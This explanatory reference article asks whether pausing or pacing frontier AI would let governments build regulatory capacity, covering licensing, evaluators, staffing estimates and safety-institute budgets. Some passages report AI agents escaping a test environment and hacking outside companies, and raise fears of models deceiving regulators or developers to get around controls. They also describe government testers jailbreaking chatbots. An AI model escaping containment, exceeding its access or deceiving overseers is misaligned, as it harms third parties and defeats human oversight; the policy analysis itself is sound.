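# Could governments build the capacity to regulate frontier AI during a pause in its development?

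## Why might a pause help governments regulate AI?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time and the work of training its successors. A few companies do that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some of the companies' staff have proposed that the whole field stop or slow down for a while. They most often argue that safety researchers need time to learn how to control the systems. Some add that governments also need time to hire technical staff, pass laws and set up inspections.

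A pause is a period in which developers may not train or improve models beyond a set level of capability or computing power. During a pause, the most advanced models that regulators have to understand stay the same from year to year. Pacing slows the advance of frontier capabilities without stopping it, so regulators still have to understand new models, though these arrive later than they otherwise would.

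Regulatory capacity is the staff, legal powers, access to information, technical methods and money that let a government set rules for AI developers and enforce them. Staff include engineers who can read a developer's test results and notice which tests are missing. Legal powers include the power to fine a company, which even people who only observe depend on. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banking regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them.

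Governments' access to information can depend on the developer's goodwill. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (September 2026) that Anthropic had decided not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced models. Published documents only partly make up for this. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

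Methods include evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. They are still immature. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, Lifland (2026) thinks disputes over whether to block a given model are hard to avoid in the current state of risk assessment. Finally, money pays for salaries and the computing time that tests use.

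An agency with a hundred engineers but no right to see unreleased models will learn about those models when the public does. Whichever resource is scarcest, such as staff or legal access, therefore tends to limit an agency's overall capacity to regulate. The capacity gap is the difference between the regulatory capacity that current AI systems require and what exists. It can widen even while an agency is growing, if the systems change faster than the agency does.

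### From a six-month halt to pacing

The best-known proposal for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

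The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use that time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers build a system of governance that included "new and capable regulatory authorities dedicated to AI", tracking of large pools of computing power, a network of auditors and certifiers, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

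Six months is a short time to put all these measures in place. In a newsletter about the letter, the Future of Life Institute wrote that they should be in place before laboratories train even larger models. Under that condition, the pause would last until the regulators existed, however long that took, rather than end after six months. The laboratories did not pause. As the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) gathered signatories' views on what should happen next.

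Later in 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on the idea among people who already thought AI dangerous. Scott Alexander summarised it in *Pause For Thought* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Nobody defended a simple six-month pause. Companies would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, and chips would keep improving in the meantime, so progress might resume with one large jump. Alexander called this stored-up progress a compute overhang. Some participants preferred to pause just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers would have the best models to study.

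David Manheim's proposal bears most directly on governments. He suggested pausing development only until there was a monitoring agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would approve small systems with little scrutiny and examine frontier models closely. Matthew Barnett objected that nobody can reliably control the length of a pause once it has begun, and pointed to temporary moratoria that became permanent. Other opponents feared that sufficiently capable AI systems would deceive the regulator during testing, so the danger would remain even once the agency was ready. Much of the disagreement is about whether a competent regulator could tell a safe model from an unsafe one. People who believe this is possible have a reason to wait for the regulator, while those who don't tend to favour a total stop.

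Three years later, the companies themselves were calling for more time. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up, in a post quoted in BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026). (Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

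A week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduced it with 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance too fast for anyone to control the results. They thought industry, government and society might need extra time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

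The 2023 letter called for a pause during which governments would set up regulators. The employees wanted some of the regulatory system in place first, because without it nobody could slow the field at all. Both approaches may be partly right, but a government needs some regulatory capacity even to enforce a pause.

Amodei made the fullest case for pacing in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. He set out three steps:

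1. Each company admits embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment, although he thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. He also wanted time for public deliberation, but most of the uses he named are technical work inside the companies. White quoted him on understanding how models work internally, tightening operational security and building models that people can trust more. A slowdown could achieve all of these technical goals without doing much to improve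 governments' ability to regulate AI.

Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland replied the next day that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible. The AI Futures Project would use the time to show China that the United States is serious and to negotiate an international slowdown. It thinks developers need many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China.

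### The premises

The argument that a pause would help governments regulate AI rests on four claims:

1. Regulatory capacity takes time to build.
2. The capacity that governments need grows as the frontier advances.
3. A pause holds that need still.
4. Governments would use the time to build capacity.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives some support to the claims that governments build capacity slowly and that their need for it is growing. He wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in the same period AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a nation of geniuses. He judged the first government responses to be at least a year behind the technology. This is the opinion of an executive whose company sells AI, but the mechanism he describes is plausible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose cybersecurity risks, and he expects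 biological risks to follow, then risks from AI systems acting on their own. Each of these risks would require different specialists and tests. Some expertise carries over from one generation of models to the next, though, so the need for regulatory capacity may grow more slowly than the models' capabilities.

The need for regulation would probably still grow during a pause. The Future of Life Institute's proposal, as explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), exempted systems already on the market and most AI research. People would keep finding new uses for those systems, including harmful ones. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose predicted that labs operating legally would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model and that others would work in secret, using computers in countries outside the agreement. A regulator would have to watch for both.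 It seems likely that a well-enforced pause would greatly slow the growth in the need for regulation, and that some of the postponed growth would come when the pause ended.

A pause would not guarantee that governments use the time it gives them. Legislators often act because they feel that a danger is near, and a halt may persuade them that the danger has passed.

### Two effects of a pause

A pause can help regulators in two ways that people often conflate. It keeps the need for regulatory capacity constant, or nearly so, while that capacity grows. It may also speed up or slow down that growth.

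Simple arithmetic shows the effect of holding need constant. Suppose that capacity and need both start at 1, that capacity grows by half each year, and that need doubles. The ratio of capacity to need falls to 1.5/2 = 0.75 after one year and 2.25/4 = 0.56 after two. If a pause freezes need at 1, the ratio instead rises to 2.25 after two years. The growth rates are illustrative, and the rest of this reference tests the assumptions behind such numbers. The table adds three variations.

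| Case, after two years | Capacity | Need | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2.25 | 4.00 | 0.56 |
| Pause, need frozen | 2.25 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Pacing, need grows by a quarter each year | 2.25 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| Pause, capacity grows by only a tenth each year | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Pause, then need jumps to where it would have been | 2.25 | 4.00 | 0.56 |

The ratio of capacity to need rises whenever capacity grows faster than need. In this model, slowing AI development would therefore be enough to raise the ratio if it brought the growth of need below 50% a year. Without any slowdown, capacity would have to grow by more than 100% a year for the ratio to rise.

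How long a freeze must last depends as much on governments' starting capacity as on the growth rates. If governments begin with a quarter of the capacity they need and expand it by 50% a year, the freeze has to last about 3.4 years for them to catch up. A six-month freeze would raise their capacity only from 25% to 31% of what they need.

The forms of pacing now under discussion would give governments less time than that. Amodei has suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. Lifland reported that, in the AI Futures Project's median estimate, such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it started in January 2027, though the uncertainty is wide. Regulatory capacity growing at 50% a year would rise by 7% in two months. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals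 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also voluntarily delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Using the same modelling, the AI Futures Project estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which it thinks is a slight underestimate.

A pause's effect on the growth of capacity itself is harder to predict. Officials who no longer had to test one new release after another could spend the time writing rules and training recruits, and engineers with less to do at AI companies might take government jobs. But enforcing the pause would take up staff. Participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed that governments would have to monitor high-performance chips to make a pause work, and a new regulator would want people with the skills to do that for its other tasks too. Political interest might also fade,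 and budgets might shrink as a result.

While a pause holds need constant, even a government that builds no capacity keeps its ratio of capacity to need at 1, which is better than the 0.56 it would have had without a pause. But if capacity stood still for two years and need then jumped to 4, the ratio would drop to 0.25, less than half of what the same government would have reached with no pause.

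## What would a licensing and inspection system for frontier AI consist of?

A government that used a pause to build regulatory capacity would need to set up several functions, each with its own staff and legal powers. Under licensing, a company may not begin or continue an activity without the regulator's prior permission. In an inspection, officials check, on site or in a company's systems, that the company is doing what the rules or its licence require. Neither works unless officials also know which models exist, can test them, and can punish a company that breaks the rules. Before the proposals of 2026, *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, a response by the research group GovAI to a White House request for information, suggested that developers might one day need a licence to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps even to develop one.

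### Registration and thresholds

A regulator learns from registration which models exist and who builds them. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a scheme that Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2023. Before deploying a frontier model in a country, a developer would file a confidential disclosure with the government covering the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, the developer's own safety tests, and what the developer knows about the model's capabilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test. Officials would need enough technical knowledge to notice an incomplete or false filing, and Hadfield expects reading filings from the whole industry to help them acquire it.

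Business customers would have to check that a model was on the register, much as employers must check that a new employee may work in the country. If the government suspended a registration, the model would quickly lose its commercial users. But this scheme covers models that reach the market, whereas a pause restricts training. To enforce a pause, a regulator would also have to make developers register large training runs before starting them, and would need an independent way to find unregistered runs.

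Thresholds determine which companies and models the rules cover. In its June Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes regulating developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train, and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Officials could check these figures in training logs and accounts. They are only a proxy for danger, though, and Anthropic notes that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall. It wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. Officials can't apply a capability threshold without testing the model first, so they would need evaluators even to decide whom the rules cover.

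A threshold can also depend on how a company uses its models. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources to other work, such as developing new applications. Officials would need information about the company's internal research to know when it had crossed a threshold.

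### Evaluation and the licence

Before training starts there is no model to test, so officials could judge only the developer's plan, including its security and what its previous model could do. Once a model exists, evaluators can examine it at different depths. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box tests, in which the evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box tests, which analyse its internal workings. Grey-box tests lie in between.

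A machine-learning engineer with ordinary access can run standard benchmarks. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is much harder. Evaluators have to build tools around the model to draw out its full abilities, and they need specialists in biological weapons as well as in AI. Some of the knowledge they need is classified, so the staff also need security clearances and secure computers.

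A licensing decision requires a standard of acceptable risk and some confidence that the tests would have revealed a danger. Governments can restrict a model without having either. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A licensing system would add criteria that companies know in advance, a record of the evidence, and a way to appeal.

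### Inspection, incidents and penalties

After granting a licence, officials would check that the developer kept to its terms. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that inspectors might want to verify: the properties of a training run, whether the developer carried out specified safety tests, the results of evaluations, what a system is doing in use, and how much computing power is involved. Inspectors can verify some of these from a data centre's logs, but others require access to staff, internal documents and unreleased models. Checking only at release would miss a model used solely for the developer's own research.

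Embedded evaluators could fill that gap. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with some and that a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry.

Incident investigation starts with a duty to report. Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. Investigators would then need the system's logs, a saved copy of the model and the right to question staff. What developers must report depends on how an incident is defined. Anthropic's definition covers the theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The escape of AI agents that OpenAI disclosed in July might not fit any of these four categories.

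Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that reportable incidents have been hard to define in cybersecurity. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report. She adds that a developer that has published a model's weights would have few incidents to report, because it cannot observe what happens to the model afterwards.

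Penalties give companies a reason to cooperate with licensing and inspection. Anthropic proposes civil penalties that increase with repeated violations and a company's global revenue, a ban on misleading safety statements, and protection for employees who report problems. Officials need lawyers and evidence that will stand up in court before they can impose a penalty. Whistleblowers can provide evidence that inspectors would not have known to look for.

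### Can the government say no?

The main designs of 2026 share many of these parts but differ in how much power they give the government over a release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposed a mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISSI (then called CAISI), the model-testing centre in the US Commerce Department, would carry out the evaluation and recommend safeguards, but it could not block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISSI missed a statutory deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wanted Congress to fund the centre and let it hire quickly before giving it these duties.

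Khan points out that the deadline weakens this rule most when the agency is busiest. She would match funding to the number of evaluations, or extend the deadline for a limited time when the agency runs late. She grants that keeping a single government censor out of the release decision has some value, and that developers would still face publicity and liability for severe harm. Neither publicity nor liability can undo a catastrophe. Under OpenAI's design, any shortage of evaluators leads directly to untested releases. A pause would temporarily ease the agency's workload, since developers would have few new models to submit.

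Anthropic's framework, released eight days later, would let the government stop a model. In the accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft. He argued that they should have to pass technical tests and audits, and that the government should block or reverse the release of those that fail. He thought governments might need stricter rules, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems came to look more like nuclear materials.

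The framework leaves open how the blocking would work. In one version, an agency reviews the developer's reports and an independent evaluator's assessment. The agency may act if these are missing, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. It could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixes the problem, or in extreme cases limits on models already in use.

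Anthropic also suggested possible safeguards against abuse of the agency's power. The agency might have to go through a court, and it might be allowed to act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second safeguard, officials would mostly check whether a competent outside evaluator had done the work properly. The agency would need fewer scientists, but its officials could not act on their own doubts if the evaluator overlooked a danger.

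Amodei went further in November. His five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing across the industry, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human involvement. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would assess risks every time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, under a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This comes closest to a licence to develop AI. Officials would have to judge models before any customer had used them, and sometimes before the models existed.

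### Simple rules and expert judgement

Some rules demand much less of officials. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out the AI Futures Project's four tentative options:

1. A temporary halt to improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could, for example, require companies to spend all their computing power on running models for customers.
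2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research done in the open. That would leave at most 5% for everything else.
3. A cap on the models that companies may use to automate AI research, perhaps limiting them to models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A maximum level of risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

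They would start with the simplest option, move to either the second or the third, and work towards the fourth. Auditors often can't tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so the second option would require companies to publish nearly all the code and output from the safety share. A company would have little reason to do valuable capability research there, because its competitors could read it.

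The table sets these options beside the company designs.

| Rule | What officials or auditors must establish | Can the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, halt | Whether any computing power goes to improving models | Yes, every new one |
| Same, computing shares | How much computing power goes to each use, and whether safety work is public | Only indirectly, by raising the minimum shares |
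| Same, cap on research use | When each model finished training, and which models researchers use | Only for use in AI research |
| Same, risk limit | How likely a company's models are to cause a catastrophe | Yes, if the risk is too high |
| OpenAI, June | What a model can do and how well its safeguards work | No |
| Anthropic, June | Whether a qualified evaluator did a proper review, and what it found | Yes, possibly through a court |
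| Amodei, November | Whether training, internal use or release poses an unacceptable risk | Yes, including during training |

Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require companies to slow down with essentially no further preparation, though preparation would make the slowdown more effective and less costly. If they are right, a government could impose a pause first and build the expert regulator during it. It may have to work in that order. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that there will be no multiyear process to set up a technical bureaucracy, and that governments will have to act with the capacity they have.

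Simple rules have other drawbacks. A halt stops harmless improvements along with dangerous ones, and a fixed share of computing power treats careful and careless developers alike. Under a risk limit, a company could advance when it had good evidence of safety, and it would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient. But a steady risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year, so assessors would have to distinguish between small probabilities of an event that has never happened. Lifland and colleagues concede that because these estimates are subjective, a risk limit is the option most exposed to an incompetent or malicious government. A halt therefore seems the better rule until a government has enough experts to judge risk, after which a risk limit seems better.

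### Who would do the checking?

The inspectors could be civil servants, government-accredited private auditors, or evaluators embedded in the companies. Stein and colleagues compared who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence and who judges it in nine auditing regimes for high-risk industries, nearly all of them American. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and the government only checks the auditors. Public bodies tended to do more where the potential harm was great, the risk was uncertain, the information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify, and a few firms dominated the market.

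They therefore recommend that public bodies carry out the most safety-critical tests of AI models themselves, especially grey-box and white-box tests. Private auditors under public supervision could handle governance audits, most security audits and black-box benchmarks.

This evidence is modest because it describes how governments arrange audits but doesn't measure which arrangements work. It is also unclear which industry AI most resembles. Stein and colleagues place advanced AI anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 3 that combines factors such as potential harm and uncertainty. Finance scores 1.5 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Someone who thinks the risks are mild could use the same comparison to argue for private auditors.

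The small number of developers is a stronger reason to have civil servants do the assessments at first. Khan notes that governments usually accredit private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to do, as in the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use. With roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. Almost no private firms are able to audit frontier AI. The number of assessments might grow with the number of model versions, and Khan thinks a mixture of government and private assessors would be reasonable. In aviation and several of the other industries that Stein and colleagues studied, public bodies learned from continued access to information, wrote more standardised guidelines, and over time passed some audits to private firms.

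Governments also have to choose which agency evaluates AI risks. The White House gave the job to the National Security Agency in June 2026, while OpenAI preferred the civilian CAISSI, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). An intelligence agency already has cleared staff and secure computers, but a civilian agency could probably publish more of its findings.

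Embedded evaluators have the best access, but their independence is open to doubt. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticised the voluntary scheme that Amodei proposed in September, citing bank supervision as a precedent. Bank supervisors are backed by government penalties, but evaluators who enter at a company's invitation are not. Karpf had also seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expected that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the company staff they work with would end up applying for jobs there, while evaluators on equal pay would depend on the company's own funders. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

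In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection would be enough to endanger the public. He now wants a law that requires every frontier company to admit evaluators and gives the government power to block models. The evaluators' findings would then have consequences, as bank supervisors' findings do. Anthropic's framework suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, assigning them to developers at random, and making them wait before they take a job in the industry. These measures would help, but they would not close the gap between evaluators' salaries and the industry's.

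No such law exists yet, so Karpf's objection still applies to current evaluators. Voluntary restraint has a mixed record. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may do research on improving its successors. But a group found in November that the company is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

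### How many officials would it take?

Stein and colleagues estimated the necessary staff in two ways. The first takes the ratio of auditing staff to industry revenue for existing US regulators and applies it to the AI industry's 2024 revenue of $25 billion. The medical device ratio gives 100 to 200 staff, the aviation ratio 600 to 900, and the nuclear cybersecurity ratio 1,250 to 2,000. They acknowledge that revenue is a poor guide to the work involved. For example, if the industry earned $100 billion from the same number of models, the aviation ratio would give about 2,900 staff.

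Their second method estimates the work needed to audit one model, assuming that the risks are high. Expert attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour would take 10 to 100 people for a month, and tests of the model's hidden abilities and tendencies would take another 10 to 100. Judging the results would take 3 to 20 people for a month, and managing the project 2 to 5. The total would be 25 to 225 person-months per model.

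A staffing estimate for the whole system also needs some assumptions:

- Each of five developers submits three models or major updates a year.
- Officials do the four tasks above, and private auditors do the rest.
- Each evaluator has ten working months a year.
- Six inspectors work permanently at each developer, which makes 30.
- Another 40 officials handle registration, licences, incidents and the supervision of private auditors.
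- The agency has one lawyer for every nine other staff. This is close to the ratio at US bank supervisors: in figures that Stein and colleagues reproduce, people who monitor companies make up 93% of the combined monitors and lawyers at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and 86% at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

Fifteen models a year would then require about 38 to 338 evaluators. With the 70 other officials and the lawyers, the agency would have roughly 120 to 450 staff. The table shows how the total changes with the system's design.

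| Case | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Halt, with no new models to evaluate | 80 | 80 |
| Officials only judge outside evaluators' work | 90 | 120 |
| Officials do the critical tests on 15 models a year | 120 | 450 |
| Officials do every audit of 15 models a year | 170 | 840 |
| Officials do the critical tests on 30 models a year, because internal models count too | 160 | 830 |

Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how many people a thorough test requires. The inputs are unlikely to all fall at the low ends of their ranges, or all at the high ends, so the true range is probably narrower. The numbers of inspectors and other officials are guesses, and doubling both would add about 80 people to every row. The figure for a halt covers only the five known developers. A government that also had to search for secret training runs elsewhere would need more staff.

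Stein and colleagues likewise concluded that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of auditing staff. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISSI. On that budget, an agency of 450 people would have about $220,000 per employee for all its expenses, including salaries and computing. That is a little over half the entry-level pay in the job advertisements Karpf saw.

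## How large are today's AI safety institutes, and how fast have they grown?

An agency that carried out the critical tests on 15 models a year would need roughly 120 to 450 staff. UK AISI already has close to 120. Its American counterpart, CAISI, probably employs a few dozen people at most, and Congress gave it $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. Neither body can license a model or force a developer to let inspectors in. Both are research organisations that a government might turn into regulators, or build regulators around.

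### Britain

The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on frontier AI in April 2023, and the taskforce became UK AISI that November. It began with almost no technical staff. In May 2024, the government announced an office in San Francisco and said the London team had more than 30 technical staff. By November 2026, UK AISI said on its home page that it had over 100 technical staff and was "scaling quickly".

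| Date | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Almost no technical staff | £100 million for the taskforce |
| May 2024 | More than 30 technical staff | |
| May 2026 | Roughly 100 employees | £360 million of government backing |
| November 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million per financial year |

Growth from 30 to 100 in two and a half years is about 62% a year. Both numbers are minimums, so the true rate could be well above or below that. A phrase like "over 100" can also stay on a website long after the actual number has changed.

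The figure for May 2026 comes from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. It seems to conflict with the institute's own count of technical staff, because UK AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The conflict may be small, though, because IFP says UK AISI and similar organisations typically have six to ten technical staff for each support worker. With 100 technical staff, UK AISI would have 110 to 117 people in total, which a journalist could fairly call roughly 100. The total would be higher if the policy teams are large.

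Budget growth is harder to measure. UK AISI reports £66 million per financial year, plus "long-term resourcing commitments". At that rate, £360 million would last about five and a half years, so it must include money for future years. The £100 million from 2023 was also a commitment rather than a yearly budget, so dividing £360 million by it would not show how fast the annual budget grew.

The institute has used this money to test models that few other outsiders could access. The Star reports that its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. One team used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. When Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States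 with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later.

AISI also tracks how frontier models' capabilities change over time. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. AISI found that recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI complete it much faster. It also found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months. A regulator would need to know the size of the gap, because a rule that binds only the leading companies gives less protection as the gap narrows.

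### The United States

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reported that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years. That amount was a maximum, because Congress gave "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of it for the centre, according to the wording quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*.

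IFP puts the centre's actual budget for 2026 at about $15 million. This exceeds its appropriation because of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, which NIST spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Appropriations therefore did not grow in three years, and after inflation they shrank.

The White House asked for $27 million for the centre for fiscal 2027. That includes a $16 million increase and 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The centre would spend $11 million of the increase on evaluating American and foreign systems, and the rest on research and published evaluations of frontier models. The White House prepared the request before Anthropic and OpenAI released the models that alarmed officials in the spring.

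Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. The House committee's bill would give NIST $1.3 billion and the Senate's $1.1 billion, down from $1.85 billion in 2026. Neither the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* nor the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives a figure for CAISSI in its summary. Much of the drop is due to one-off projects that legislators added in 2026. But according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), the House version would also cut the agency's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $725 million, so a larger AI centre would have to compete with other programmes for less money.

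The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026). Stopgaps normally hold agencies at the previous year's rate, and the loan covered only 2025 and 2026. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) again gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year. Unless NIST found money elsewhere, the centre started fiscal 2027 with about a third less funding than the year before.

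A separate bill would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports.

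### What would a fully staffed centre cost?

IFP made the most detailed public attempt to find that number. It listed the tasks that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gives the centre, talked to people at leading evaluation organisations, and estimated what team each task would need and how much that team would cost.

IFP starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and internal services, which gives about $350,000 per employee. It adds 10% for other overheads, then increases that total by 10% for contractors and grants and 8% for computing. One employee therefore costs 350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18, or about $454,000 a year, including a share of everything the centre buys.

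If the published cost of each group of tasks covers only its staff, dividing by $350,000 gives the size of each team.

| Tasks | Cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
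| Total before support staff and other costs | $52.0 million | 149 |

Adding support staff at IFP's ratios, then overheads, contracts and computing, raises the total to $74–79 million. IFP's figure is "up to" $84 million, so the other $5–10 million must come from costs that these ratios leave out. The method is sound enough for a rough budget, but it assumes the same salary for everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers.

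In its own budget request, the centre asks for $16 million to support 34 posts, or about $472,000 each, which is within 4% of IFP's figure. The same cost per head gives a rough estimate of CAISSI's present size and of how many staff the various proposals would fund.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriations, 2024 to 2026 | 22 |
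| $15 million | The same, with the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | House bill | 44 |
| $27 million | White House request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP, all assigned tasks | 185 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 220 |

These staff numbers are estimates based on funding. CAISSI may have more staff if other agencies lend it some, or fewer if it spends heavily on computing. ABC News called the centre "tiny" and reported departures and the lack of a permanent director, so the true number may well be at the low end.

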